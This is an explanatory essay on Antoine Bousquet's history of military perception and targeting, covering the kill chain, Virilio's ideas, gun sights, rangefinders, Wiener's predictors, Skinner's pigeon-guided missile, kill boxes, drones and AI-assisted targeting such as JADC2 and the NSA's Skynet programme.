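# Antoine Bousquet on military perception, targeting and the automation of the kill chain

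## Bousquet's work and the ideas it starts from

Antoine Bousquet is a political scientist who studies how science and technology have shaped modern war. One of his main arguments is that armies have spent several centuries joining sight to targeting, the whole process of finding something, fixing its position and directing force at it, and that human eyes have come to serve the weapon more than they direct it. He set this out in the article *Lethal visions* (2017) and at greater length in the book *The Eye of War* (2018), which covers technologies from the telescope to the drone.

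Bousquet taught international relations at Birkbeck, University of London. He told the Swedish Defence University in *He wants to bridge war studies and strategic thinking* that after 14 years at the university he wanted "to experience something different", and he moved to Stockholm in June 2021. His first book, *The Scientific Way of Warfare* (2009, second edition 2022), divides modern military history into four periods by the technology that armies took as their model of order: the clock, the engine, the computer and the network.

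Since July 2026 he and Matthew Ford, of the same university's war studies department, have also led AI-WAR, a research network on artificial intelligence and autonomous systems in war. It aims to build up Swedish social science and humanities research on the subject, which is still scattered across disciplines, and to connect it with research abroad. WASP-HS, a national programme on AI and society, is giving the network SEK 1.5 million over three years, according to the Swedish Defence University's *New research network to explore AI and warfare*. The funding is modest, as are the plans for seminars, workshops and some grant support.

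### The kill chain

Bousquet's argument is easier to follow with the military's own account of targeting in view. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that early in the next century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. The phrase became an unofficial slogan, and the service later added "engage" and "assess", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out six steps for dealing with targets that nobody had planned for:

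1. Find: sensors detect something that may be a target.
2. Fix: operators turn more sensors on it, to confirm what it is and to locate it precisely enough for a strike.
3. Track: they keep it under continuous observation. If they lose it, they return to fixing, or even to finding.
4. Target: staff decide what effect they want and which weapon should produce it. They check the plan against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the damage to civilians, and obtain approval.
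5. Engage: they confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who attacks.
6. Assess: sensors collect evidence of the result, and commanders decide whether to strike again.

Mike Benitez, an Air Force officer, gives an example from the invasion of Iraq in *It's About Time* (2017). At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Most of the hour passed before a B-1 bomber changed course to strike at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. The strike was quick but failed to kill Hussein, whom American soldiers captured that December.

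Four of the six steps (find, fix, track and assess) consist mainly of observation, so a history of seeing can also be a history of killing at a distance. Approval belongs to the fourth step, "target", which can be the longest according to the doctrine and is under the most pressure to get shorter. General John Jumper, then head of Air Combat Command, wanted the whole process down to "single-digit minutes" by 2000. An armed drone can find and fix a target almost simultaneously, and its crew may then fire without lengthy coordination. Benitez argues for dropping "target" from the chain altogether because approval rules vary between operations and so belong outside it.

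AI enters this chain in two forms that people often confuse. An AI decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to approve. In 2000, Jumper imagined a similar program that would work out the best combination of aircraft and weapons and then prompt the planner to decide whether to go ahead. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. In Benitez's sketch, operators fire the weapon first, and it finds and fixes its target on the way. It may then send its evidence back and wait for permission, in which case a person still decides on the strike. It is autonomous in the strict sense only if its operators gave permission at launch, so that it can finish the chain alone.

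The definitions depend on whether a person approves the particular strike after the machine has selected it. They leave open how much that approval is worth when the person has seen only what the software presented. In the Swedish Defence University's *How AI can improve military decision support* (2025), Peter Bovet Emanuel, who defended a doctoral thesis on AI in military targeting in May 2025, says his research challenges the dominant view that humans "remain in control and make the final decisions". Bousquet came to a similar doubt through history, starting from the ideas of a French theorist of the 1980s.

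### Virilio's logistics of perception

Paul Virilio (1932–2018) wrote about war, speed and architecture. His phrase "logistics of perception" refers to the way armies produce, move and use images, which have to reach the front just as ammunition does. His main case is the First World War. In *War and Cinema*, he describes how long-range guns fired at enemies their crews could not see, and how the shelling destroyed the landmarks on which maps depended, so armies had to keep reconstructing the front from aerial photographs. France's yearly output of optical glass, used in rangefinders, periscopes and lenses, rose from 40 tonnes to 140 during the war.

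An image also has to reach someone who believes it. In May 1940 a French reconnaissance lieutenant named Chéry reported German armoured divisions advancing through the Ardennes without resistance. The general staff had long held that the Ardennes were impassable, and set the report aside. Virilio uses the episode to illustrate the speed of modern war, but it illustrates the word "logistics" just as well, because the observation was correct but had no effect.

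His most quoted claim is stronger. He wrote that one function repeats itself from the watch-tower through the balloon and the reconnaissance aircraft to the satellite, "the eye's function being the function of a weapon". The sentence opens the blog selection *Excerpts from Paul Virilio's War and Cinema* (2012). It could mean only that armies look at things in order to be able to strike them. A stricter reading is that seeing and striking become a single operation, which Virilio thought missiles with cameras or heat sensors in their noses had brought about. With these missiles, he wrote, "nothing now distinguishes the functions of the weapon and the eye".

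Film holds Virilio's history together. A key figure is Étienne-Jules Marey, whose nineteenth-century photographic rifle borrowed the revolving cylinder of the Colt revolver and anticipated the Lumière brothers' movie camera. Virilio opens one chapter in 1904 because that year Marey died and an army first used a searchlight in battle, at Port Arthur. Such coincidences are suggestive, but they do not show that one event caused the other. The essay *Virilio, War, and Technology* plainly states a common complaint about Virilio, that he never worked out a systematic theory of technology and leaned towards technophobia.

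### What Bousquet keeps and what he changes

Bousquet keeps Virilio's ideas of the logistics of perception and the convergence of eye and weapon. Anna Feuer, then a doctoral student at Yale, pointed out in her review *When Looks Can Kill* (2019) that this premise "is not itself original". Bousquet builds a different history on it, replacing cinema at the centre with a long series of instruments, which he groups by what they do: sensing (telescopes, radar, infrared), imaging (aerial photography, satellites, and machine vision, in which a computer identifies what an image contains) and mapping (from survey maps to satellite positioning). Together they make up what he calls the martial gaze, all the sensing used in war, by eye or by instrument, that exposes what it detects to attack. A fourth heading, hiding, covers camouflage, decoys and concealment, which prompt the development of new sensors.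 Virilio also wrote about radar and camouflage, but as episodes in the history of the moving image, whereas Bousquet examines how each device worked and what else had to be in place for it to work.

Bousquet takes the idea of an assemblage from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. An assemblage is a working combination of people, devices and institutions in which no part alone explains what the whole does. In the passage of his book that defines the term, quoted by the Brazilian economist Eduardo Mariutti in *O Olho da Guerra* (2023), Bousquet rejects treating technical objects either as neutral tools of human will or as "mere conveyer belts" for wider social forces. He argues that objects shape and constrain the people around them, and change along with the arrangements they belong to. Mariutti thinks this frees Bousquet from Virilio's catastrophic tone.

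One familiar view holds that technology drives society, and another that society shapes technology. Bousquet, in his own summary of *The Eye of War*, calls this opposition "sterile" and proposes instead a "machinic history" that goes back and forth between the mechanism of a device and the setting in which people used it. Lieutenant Chéry's flight shows why one might want such a history. The aircraft made the observation possible, but an institution's settled belief made it useless, so neither view explains the case by itself.

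Bousquet may not always keep to this method, which is meant to avoid determinism, because his forecasts sometimes sound deterministic. Jairus Grove, a political scientist at the University of Hawai'i, noticed how much of the book is about prototypes and gadgets that never saw service. Grove's essay *A Martial Gaze Conscious of Itself* (2019) mentions a targeting system that used pigeons. A history with so many dead ends is hard to read as steady progress towards a fixed goal. Yet in *Returning the Gaze* (2019), his reply to commentators, Bousquet wrote of the "seemingly inexorable logic of the martial gaze" and saw little prospect of a change of course.

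### The argument from linear perspective

The history begins in fifteenth-century Italy, with the architects Filippo Brunelleschi and Leon Battista Alberti and the technique of linear perspective. The choice looks odd for a book about weapons, and the reason for it is geometrical. Suppose a painter keeps one eye at a fixed point and looks through an upright pane of glass at distance *d*. The top of a column that rises to a height *h* above eye level, and stands at distance *z* from the eye, will appear on the glass at a height *y* above eye level, where

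*y = d × h / z*.

A column of the same height appears half as tall at twice the distance. Anyone who follows the rule gets the same picture, whatever their talent. The rule also works backwards. If *h* is known and *y* can be measured, the distance to the column can be calculated as *z = d × h / y*, without judgement, experience or a living eye.

Perspective interests Bousquet because it turned seeing into a "rational – and therefore automatable – procedure". Once seeing follows rules, a device can carry them out. Yet perspective also seemed to put the human observer in command, since it arranges the whole visible world around one person's viewpoint. In *Linear Perspective, the Modern Subject, and the Martial Gaze*, her discussion of the chapter, the political geographer Katharine Hall extends the argument to René Descartes, who distrusted his senses and trusted geometry. In his reply, Bousquet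 welcomed the addition, conceded that others had long criticised the modern drive to master the world through knowledge, and claimed originality only for stressing its military side.

Feuer called the attempt to present today's targeting as the necessary culmination of perspective "a little strained", and the connection "too generic to warrant the emphasis of a whole chapter". She acknowledged that armies rely on methods that descend from early modern geometry, including cartography and photogrammetry (taking measurements from photographs).

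That concession matters more than she allows. Photogrammetry reverses the painter's rule, using two photographs of an object, taken from known positions, to work out where it stands. Cameras, maps and optical rangefinders owe a specific debt to perspective, but the debt is weaker elsewhere. Bousquet maintains, in a passage that Hall quotes, that even sensing far outside visible light remains "fundamentally tributary" to the Renaissance link between vision and space. But radar finds distance by timing an echo, without a picture. It shares with Alberti the assumption that space is uniform and measurable, but that assumption underlies most of modern science and engineering, so "generic" is a fair word for radar's debt to perspective.

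Geometry also cannot explain why armies took it up, since painters and architects used the same rules for centuries without building weapons. Perspective helps explain how machines could take over part of the work of seeing, but they did so because of the wars themselves, in which guns could fire farther than the eye could see and aircraft moved too fast for it to follow. However, Bousquet's reply to the other commentators describes a looser aim than the one Feuer attributes to him. He wanted to trace military perception as far back as he could, and he called the drone in his subtitle "a sop to the marketing imperatives of academic publishing".

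### The special issue on becoming a weapon

*Lethal visions* came out a year before the book, in a special issue of the journal *Critical Studies on Security* about how things become weapons. In their introduction to the issue, *Becoming weapon*, Bousquet, Grove and Nisha Shah (2017) asked what makes something a weapon and how materials, institutions and ways of speaking combine to produce one, and they declined to give a fixed definition. They argued that no artefact is a weapon by nature, but that even a passenger aircraft or a piece of broken glass can become one. Some weapons settle into a lasting form, like the Kalashnikov rifle, which has hardly changed in sixty years, while the improvised bombs of Iraq and Afghanistan never did because their makers kept adapting them to each new counter-measure.

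The contributors disagreed about whether humans are in charge. Hall, writing as Katherine Kindervater, read the drone strike as the fulfilment of a human project to command war perfectly by removing fallible humans from it. Bousquet saw people losing command in much the same history of vision and reason. In his account, perception separates from the body as it becomes more rational, and the human eye becomes one component among others. The introduction quotes his conclusion that perception itself is caught up in "an unrelenting process of becoming-weapon". As evidence, he describes four successive ways of joining sight to weapon, which he calls orders of targeting: aiming, ranging, tracking and guiding.

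## How aiming, ranging, tracking and guiding tied the eye to the weapon

Each order of targeting addresses a problem that the previous one left unsolved. A gunner who points accurately will still miss if the distance is wrong, and the right distance is little use if the target has moved by the time the shell lands. In the abstract of *Lethal visions*, Bousquet defines aiming as the alignment of the line of sight with the line of fire, ranging as the measurement of distance, tracking as following a target and predicting its movement, and guiding as directed navigation to the target's position. He pairs each with a "corporeal regimentation", the way a body must hold itself, look and move for the device to work. The pairing strengthens the argument considerably, because the geometry of a targeting problem often determines quite exactly what the operator's eyes and hands must do.

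### Aiming

A bullet leaves along the barrel, but the shooter looks from a point above it. Sights make the shooter's line of sight and the bullet's path meet at the target. Naval gunners long did this crudely by lining up the top of the breech and the top of the muzzle with the target, which was called sighting along the "line of metal". Because a cannon tapers towards the muzzle, this pointed the bore slightly upwards and roughly allowed for the fall of the shot. Gunners judged the tilt of the deck by watching a round shot swing from a spar. They also estimated their powder charges, so finer sights would have helped them little.

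Rifled barrels and better propellants changed that. Mariutti estimates that a musket was lethal to about 75 metres, while a First World War rifleman could hit a target at 300. At 300 metres, an aiming error of one milliradian (a thousandth of a radian, about the width of 1 mm seen from 1 m away) shifts the bullet by 30 cm, enough to turn a hit in the chest into a miss. Because the barrel and sights are rigid, the shooter has to adjust their body to them. The shooter rests a cheek against the stock, sights with one eye, holds their breath and pulls the trigger without disturbing anything else.

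The same accuracy forced everyone else on the battlefield to behave differently. European armies had dressed their soldiers in vivid colours since the late seventeenth century, partly to help them recognise one another through the smoke. Bousquet writes in *The Eye of War*, as quoted by Mariutti, that accurate long-range fire turned visibility "into a dangerous liability".

### Ranging

A shell falls as it flies, so the gunner must raise the barrel by an amount that depends on the distance. A practised guess may do at a few hundred metres, but it fails at several kilometres. The optical rangefinder replaces the guess with the measurement of an angle. It is a long tube with a window at each end, and light from the target enters the two windows from slightly different directions. If *b* is the distance between the windows (the baseline) and *θ* is the angle between the two directions (the parallax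 angle, in radians), the range *R* is roughly

*R = b / θ*.

Unlike the painter's rule worked backwards, this needs no knowledge of the target's height. The weakness lies in how small the angle is. With a baseline of 1 m and a target at 2,000 m, it is 0.5 milliradians. A small misreading *δθ* produces an error in range of about

*δR = R² × δθ / b*,

so an operator who misreads the angle by 0.05 milliradians gets the distance wrong by about 200 m. At 4,000 m the same slip costs 800 m, because the error grows with the square of the range. A baseline of 10 m would cut each figure to a tenth, which is why warships carried such long rangefinders.

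However long the rangefinder's tube, the last step was a narrow visual judgement by the operator. In a coincidence rangefinder, the operator sees the target cut into two halves and turns a knob until they join. In a stereoscopic rangefinder, the operator looks through a separate window with each eye and turns the knob until a reference mark seems to float at the same depth as the target. The stereoscopic type requires good, well-matched sight in both eyes, so armies had to select operators as well as train them.

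Lone Sentry's *Sighting and Fire Control Equipment* describes a German anti-aircraft director, an instrument that supplied data to the guns. Its crew divided the work so that none of them had to judge the whole shot. They clamped a stereoscopic rangefinder to the director, mounted two tracking telescopes and four others on the rangefinder, and checked them against one distant point so that they all pointed along the same line. They followed the aircraft by turning separate handwheels for traverse and elevation, and a drum showed the range.

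### Tracking

According to Naval Ordnance and Gunnery's *Radar and Optics*, a ship engaging a target must know the target's range, bearing and elevation, and how fast each is changing. The rates matter because the target keeps moving while the shell is in the air. If an aircraft crosses at 100 metres per second and the shell takes 10 seconds to arrive, the gun must aim 1,000 metres ahead of the aircraft. A 5 per cent error in the estimated speed puts the burst 50 metres off target. The calculation is also circular, because the flight time depends on the aircraft's future position, which itself depends on the flight time. No crew could solve this by eye several times a minute for a target moving in three dimensions.

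Prediction also gave targets a new way to defend themselves. In the First World War, some ships carried irregular zebra-like stripes that made it hard to tell which way they were facing and therefore where they were heading. An enemy gunner could see such a ship clearly and still aim at the wrong point ahead of it.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on the anti-aircraft version of the problem from 1940. *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (Wiener, 1942) explains that the obvious method is to multiply the aircraft's velocity by the shell's flight time and add the result to the aircraft's present position. This is exact only if the aircraft flies perfectly straight and the instruments are perfect. Wiener's first alternative did well on straight stretches but overshot enormously whenever the aircraft changed course. He then used statistics to seek the prediction that minimised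 the average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. This method relies on autocorrelation, which measures how closely a quantity is related to its own value a fixed time later. He admitted that average squared error was a poor criterion for gunnery, where "one miss is as useless as another".

Wiener had to separate the aircraft's motion from the errors of the people tracking it. When he broke the record of one test flight, course 303, into slow and fast components, he found a marked gap at a period of about 13.5 seconds. He attributed the slower components to the aircraft and treated the faster ones as the operators' tracking error, noise to be filtered out.

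The engineer Julian Bigelow, who worked with Wiener, went further and made use of human error. He had clockwork move a light across a wall while a person tried to follow it with a second light. The control felt misleading to the hand and set the second light's speed instead of its position. Wiener described the task as "strictly beyond his capacity for accurate performance". The second light's wobbling path was similar enough to an aircraft's to serve as test data, with the person at the controls simulating the enemy pilot.

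The results disappointed him. In January 1943 he compared three methods on two recorded flights, counting a burst within 40 yards (37 m) as a hit. Two extended a straight line from an earlier "memory point" through the aircraft's present position. If the memory point was 10 seconds back and the shell would be in flight for 20 seconds, the predicted position was twice as far ahead of the aircraft as the memory point was behind it. The third method corrected a straight-line prediction statistically.

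| Method | Hits on course 303 | Hits on course 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory point at the start of the run | 6 | 35 |
| Memory point 10 seconds back | 22 | 55 |
| Statistical correction | 23 | 49 |

Overall the simple 10-second rule won by 77 hits to 72. Wiener concluded that elaborate predictors had reached diminishing returns, and that further effort should go into faster production and ease of use. He also judged that it was not worth trying to predict the paths of aircraft taking evasive action at 10,000 feet or more. The geometry supports this judgment, since an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second in a steady turn of one *g* ends up about 450 m to the side of its old line after 10 seconds.

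His reports are good evidence for Bousquet's claim that engineers had come to analyse an operator's vision as one more signal in a circuit. They are weaker evidence of growing mastery over the target, because a pilot could defeat the calculations by turning.

### Guiding

A shell cannot correct its course once it has left the barrel. A guided projectile can, by comparing its heading with the target's position and steering to close the gap. During the Second World War, the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, built a glider that could carry a 1,000-pound bomb and had a mechanism to move its wings, but it still needed a way to determine which direction to steer. NIST's *The Saga of the Bird-Brained Bombers* recounts that RCA engineers first put a television camera on board so that an operator could steer by the picture, but interference ruined the signal.

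The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed using pigeons to guide missiles instead. Skinner (1960) called the scheme "a crackpot idea" in *Pigeons in a Pelican*, which also describes how it worked. A lens in the nose of the missile threw an image of the ground onto a translucent plate. A pigeon sat behind the plate in a harness that left only its head and neck free, trained to peck at the target for grain. Four air valves rested against the edges of the plate, and each peck jarred them open for a moment. Pecks at the centre let in equal amounts of air on all sides. If the image drifted by as little as a quarter of an inch, more air entered on one side, and the difference in pressure sent a correction to the steering.

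Skinner's team trained the birds to ignore patches that represented clouds or anti-aircraft fire and to keep working through pistol shots, vibration and spells in a centrifuge. The team could make a bird peck so hard that the base of its beak became inflamed. One bird held a simulated missile on a street intersection in an aerial photograph for five minutes, although a pause of a second or two would have lost the target. For reliability, the final design used three pigeons and followed the majority. The team also worked out a version that punished a bird for choosing a different ship from the other two, until it switched to theirs.

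Skinner first tested a pigeon in the spring of 1940, so Feuer's review is wrong to trace the idea to Japanese kamikaze attacks, which began in 1944. Skinner said he chose pigeons because they were cheap, compact and good at recognising patterns, because an enemy could not jam them as it could a radio link, and above all because they were "readily expendable". The wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development awarded the food company General Mills, which was backing Skinner, $25,000 to develop the system, according to MIT Technology Review. The Office refused to extend the contract in January 1944, and a final hearing did not save the project. One scientist involved argued from his equations that the missile would swing wildly and lose its target, although another had watched the simulator track well.

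The pigeon is the clearest case of a living eye used as a component. Its handlers used its sight, its neck and its appetite, and made sure that nothing else about it could affect the result. Skinner, quoted by Feuer, said "We have used pigeons" because the bird "can be made into a machine, from all practical points of view". The system never flew in combat, so it shows how engineers thought about seeing, not how anyone fought. The Navy chose radar for the glide bomb, which became known as the Bat and saw action in the Pacific late in the Second World War. Within a few years, this line of weapons had gone from guidance by a distant human eye to guidance by a bird's eye in the nose, and then to radar.

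Television guidance returned in Vietnam with the Walleye, a glide bomb with a camera in its nose. The crew picked out the target on a cockpit screen, and electronics in the bomb locked on to an area of sharp contrast in the picture. After release the bomb steered to keep that area centred, so the aircraft could turn away. In Bousquet's account, as Feuer reports it, television began the "definitive untethering of the human eye from its corporeal shell".

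Guidance made bombing far more precise. According to Mariutti, destroying one building took 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and about 300 in Vietnam, while today a single guided missile can be enough. The Walleye also complicates the story of ever stricter regimentation, because its better guidance relieved the body of a discipline that the earlier orders had imposed. A television operator steering by hand must watch the screen until impact, whereas the Walleye's crew were free once the bomb had locked on.

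### Light as a weapon

Most of the work in aiming, ranging, tracking and guiding arises because projectiles are slow and heavy. Bullets drop, so gunners must know the range, and shells take seconds to arrive, so predictors must calculate how far ahead of the target to aim. A laser beam has neither problem. Light crosses 2,000 metres in about seven millionths of a second, during which an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second moves less than a millimetre, so the beam hits what the optics point at.

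This is why Bousquet ends his history with the laser. In 2017 he thought the culmination of this process "may well lie" in a laser weapon that would join perception and annihilation but no longer need the eye that had started it. By 2019 he was calling laser weapons "a logical culmination", and he found it apt that they were first used to blind people. *Becoming weapon* also notes the irony that the human eye is uniquely vulnerable to them.

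The physics supports only part of this. A high-energy laser usually has to heat one spot on its target for several seconds. To keep the beam within 10 cm at 2,000 m while the target moves, the mount must hold its direction to 0.05 milliradians, the same angle that ruined the rangefinder reading. The system no longer has to predict the target's movement during a projectile's flight, but it must track the target continuously and more precisely than before. Radar or a heat-sensitive camera normally has to find the target first, and cloud, smoke and dust weaken the beam. Seeing and destroying remain separate acts even when they share an optical path, because a beam suited to looking is far too weak to burn through metal.

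Bousquet's forecast is right about the geometry of the beam, but military use has also not followed it so far. Most military lasers serve ranging and guiding: they measure distance or mark a target for a bomb or missile. Laser weapons have reached combat. Israel's defence ministry announced in May 2025 that its forces had shot down drones with them, and it delivered the first Iron Beam laser system to the military that December. These are defensive weapons against cheap aircraft, and guns, missiles and explosive drones still did nearly all the killing in the wars of 2025 and 2026. An international protocol, agreed in 1995 and in force since 1998, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Governments agreed on the ban before such weapons came into wide use, which fits poorly with a history in which one step leads to the next.

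### From a disciplined eye to a dominated operator

Bousquet's larger thesis, which does not depend on lasers, is that perception is part of the weapon, whereas people usually think of a weapon as an extension of its user, as a telescope extends the eye. In the book's conclusion, he writes that perception "becomes a process without a subject", although he adds that the process may produce its own kinds of subject. In their introduction to the special issue, Bousquet and colleagues put the consequence more strongly, writing that weaponry comes to exert "ever more dominance on its putative originator".

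The four orders leave little doubt about the discipline, but discipline alone does not prove dominance. A violinist also submits to years of drill in posture and fine movement, and can do more as a result. The engineer George Philbrick observed in 1945 that people "track" during every conscious moment, using the error in their alignment to correct it. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996) takes its title from that remark. If Philbrick was right, the gun director used an ordinary human skill and did not have to create a new kind of servant.

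Wiener's letter of January 1943 comes closest to showing dominance. One predictor let its operator choose the memory point, and Wiener advised against this because it gave the operator "too much" freedom of judgement. The machine was to set this point instead. But Wiener recommended the change to other officials, in order to get more hits. The operator lost discretion to designers and commanders, who exercised it through the device. Project Pigeon supports the same conclusion. Skinner complained that his birds were easier to control than the physicists who judged them, and the committee kept the power to reject his weapon.

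Bousquet has a good reply to this. The committee could reject pigeons, but the Navy then chose radar, and nobody proposed going back to unguided bombs. Those at the top may be free to choose between devices but not to leave the contest. In that case, though, an enemy confines them. Wiener's sponsors noted that if guns became deadly enough against aircraft flying straight, pilots would have to stop flying straight, and the achievement would lose most of its value. Bousquet himself wrote that "no advantage gained on the field of battle is ever final". Such rivalry can explain why the four orders followed one another, without assuming that weapons have any control over their makers.

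The book lacks an account of what the devices did to the people who used them. Oliver Belcher, a geographer who reviewed it, complained that the new kinds of subject it mentions "remain largely unexplored". Bousquet's closing image, of a person inside a camera obscura, is milder than the talk of dominance. A camera obscura is a dark room into which a lens projects an image of the world outside, and air forces once used them to score practice bombing runs. In the passage that Geographical Imaginations' *The eyes have it…* quotes, this person is both a "passive object" of targeting and an "active if compliant agent" who helps to improve it. Unlike Skinner's pigeons, a person can withdraw that compliance for a reason, provided that the work gives them enough time and lets them see enough.

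## From gun sights to drones and algorithmic targeting

Aiming, ranging, tracking and guiding all involve a target that a person or device is observing at the time. Much of the rest of *The Eye of War* covers imaging and mapping, which let armies store observations, copy them and send them elsewhere, so that people who never saw the target can strike it later. Imaging and mapping lead to AI more directly than the gun sight does, but stored observations, unlike the view through a gun sight, can go out of date.

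### Photographs, coordinates and machine vision

Unlike a scout's report or sketch, a photograph lets people who were never there examine the scene for themselves, and it can be copied and compared with earlier photographs. Bousquet gives the largest role in this to cameras on aircraft and later on satellites, which could observe whole countries regardless of their borders. Stored images also split the work of observation between interpreters and bomber crews. In a passage of the book that Mariutti quotes, an interpreter could study an aerial photograph at length, while the bomber crew might have only seconds to recognise the same target from a different angle. Camouflage that failed to fool the interpreter could still protect a position by delaying the crew.

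A digital image is a grid of numbers, so a computer can, for example, subtract last week's image from today's to check whether a vehicle has moved. Machine vision goes further and matches patterns in the numbers to labels such as "truck" or "launcher", usually with a score for how well they fit. Bousquet notes that such machines can increasingly act on what they identify, and they need no visible picture to do so. Virilio had made that point in *The Vision Machine* (1988), where he imagined machine perception from which people would be "totally excluded". Mariutti finds this too bleak, because a military system still has to present its results to somebody.

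To strike from a distance, an army also needs to know the location of the target it sees in an image. Feuer reports from the book that the French army entered the First World War with an obsolete 1:80,000 map, on which a millimetre represents 80 m of ground. Surveyors later laid a single grid over the whole planet, which gave every point coordinates. A satellite receiver finds its place on the grid by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several satellites and multiplying each delay by the speed of light to get its distance from each one. The timing has to be extremely exact, because light covers 300 m in a millionth of a second. Feuer writes that the satellites' atomic clocks are accurate to better than a second in 300,000 years. That is a drift of at most about nine billionths of a second a day, or just under 3 m of distance.

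The Walleye followed a patch of contrast in its camera image, but a satellite-guided bomb does not have to sense its target. It flies to a set of coordinates regardless of what is there. Virilio's phrase about the eye and the weapon fits this only loosely. Bousquet's idea of an assemblage fits better, because other parts of the system observe the target, often much earlier, and the weapon receives only the coordinates. If the record behind those coordinates is wrong, the bomb will hit the wrong thing even when its guidance works as intended.

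### The kill box

Bousquet illustrates the result with the kill box, a bounded volume of space where forces may strike targets without further coordination. According to the book, as Mariutti quotes it, the first kill boxes, in the 1991 Gulf War, covered "around 900 cubic kilometers (roughly the area of New York City)". Defense One's *When the Enemy Is Everywhere* (2016) also compares the volume to the city's area, but gives it as 350 cubic miles. Since 350 *square* miles is about 900 square kilometres, the figure was probably an area mistakenly given in cubic units.

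The American planning grid, introduced around 20 January 1991, gives a firmer figure. Each box spanned 30 minutes of latitude by 30 minutes of longitude and was divided into quarters. At Kuwait's latitude a box measured about 55 km by 48 km, or more than 2,600 square kilometres, and a quarter covered about 670. The book's figure is therefore closer to a quarter than to a full box.

Planners used the grid to organise human observation, assigning flights to particular boxes so that pilots could study one stretch of desert beforehand. From February, pairs of fighters called Killer Scouts kept watch over chosen boxes in daylight. One pair observed while a second flew to or from the tanker aircraft and a third refuelled. The scouts arrived about 15 minutes before the first attackers and directed them to the best targets. At night, crews used heat sensors to find dug-in tanks, which cooled at a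 different rate from the sand around them. Even so, agencies' estimates of how many vehicles the bombing had destroyed varied widely.

The box relaxed coordination between units, but they still had to identify their targets. Defense One goes too far in describing forces inside one as "completely free to open fire". American doctrine from 2005 gave no-fire areas priority within a box. Defense One also quotes Air Force Major Greg Defore, who explained in 2003 that crews had to recognise a hostile target visually, and that a vehicle that was certainly not friendly might still be carrying food aid.

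In Bousquet's account, forces then used smaller, more flexible kill boxes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Armed drones made it possible in principle to open a box anywhere, and the box shrank to the size of a single body. American soldiers call targeting at this scale putting "warheads on foreheads".

The last step is partly figurative. A kill box reduces the number of approvals needed, because many aircraft can attack within it without asking again. By late 2014 the United States had carried out 500 targeted strikes away from battlefields, according to an article that Mariutti quotes. The president routinely reviewed and approved strikes on named people, which added an approval. The comparison works better for "signature strikes", in which forces attack unidentified people whose behaviour and contacts match a pattern. Although the area under fire became much smaller, it became harder to know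 who was inside it.

### Targeting individuals and losing the politics

Bousquet, borrowing terms from the military writer Glenn Voelz, describes a shift from "status-based" targeting of units and equipment to "identity-based" targeting of individuals, cells and networks. A crew can recognise a tank by its shape, but analysts have to infer membership of a network from phone calls, movements and contacts.

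Matthew Ford, now Bousquet's colleague in Stockholm, argued in *Totalising the State through Vision and War* that this traps strategy in a tactical contest. Modern targets appear only briefly, he argued, so armies try to hit them faster while their opponents try to hide better. The contest favours "tactical engagement over identifying political solutions". Ford connected it with an old Western hope of winning wars by decisive battle, and warned that targeting systems could build in prejudices about non-Western enemies.

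Bousquet largely agreed, replying that an army that treats a person as a risk score or a node in a network disregards that person's politics altogether. But he resisted the idea of a fixed Western way of war. He cited the historian Russell Weigley, who found that armies consistently sought decisive battle only between 1631 and 1815, and that even Napoleon's victories brought no lasting peace.

Weigley's finding also weakens the case against the technology. If battles failed to settle political disputes two centuries before the drone, precision targeting cannot be the main reason force fails to settle them now. Bousquet blames it only in part. Individual targeting does add a way to keep fighting without deciding what would end the war, because the target list can always grow.

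### Drones and AI as late cases

An armed drone combines the video image, the coordinates and the weapon in one system. Bousquet called its use in targeted killings the best example of global targeting, but drones were not his starting point. He began the project before they became a major academic subject, and the book covers them only briefly, near the end. He thought much of the writing on drones focused too heavily on the present and on how revolutionary they supposedly were.

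In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2024), Bousquet said that robotics and AI had become "central to a new wave of operational concepts" as the United States returned to great-power competition. His examples were decision-centric warfare, which aims to out-decide the enemy; mosaic warfare, which combines many small, replaceable units; and hyperwar, in which machines set the pace. In his view, all three draw on older ideas about networks and swarms, which still dominate military thinking although they have failed to deliver the superiority their advocates promised. He also cited Ukraine, where drone swarms are used alongside trenches and heavy artillery, as a reminder that new ways of fighting more often add to old ones than replace them. These comments are more cautious than his 2019 remarks about an "inexorable logic".

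### Does automation extend sight or replace it?

Hendrik Huelss, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, thinks military AI is taking over observation and shrinking the role of human sight, which he calls de-visualisation. His article *Transcending the fog of war* (2024) examines Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a US programme to connect sensors, data and commanders across the armed services. American officers have long described combat decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. JADC2 shortens this loop to sensing, making sense and acting, and its 2022 strategy relies on automatic exchanges between machines to extract and process the data. Commanders still look at a screen, but it shows recommendations that software has drawn from data no person has viewed.

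His most telling example is Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme that used no camera. It searched mobile-phone records for patterns of travel and calling typical of al-Qaeda couriers. In leaked files, the person with the most suspicious profile was Ahmad Zaidan, whom the agency listed as a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad and had interviewed Osama bin Laden. His job explained the pattern, but the software's map showed only his journeys, not the reason for them. Huelss adopts the phrase "algorithmic fog of war" for this kind of uncertainty, which comes from the same systems that are meant to reduce it.

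Much of his evidence on JADC2 consists of official plans and companies' advertising, and he acknowledges that little information about the programme is public. Human sight had also become less important long before AI. *Lethal visions*, as quoted by Huelss, already described operators who work with "second-order visualisations of these sensor inputs", a description that fits a radar screen. But a radar operator has to work out what a blip is, whereas the file on Zaidan already included an interpretation. Extension and replacement happen together in different parts of the assemblage, because software of this kind lets an army observe far more than before while the officer who approves a strike sees less of the evidence behind it.

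### Hiding, and people who were not hiding

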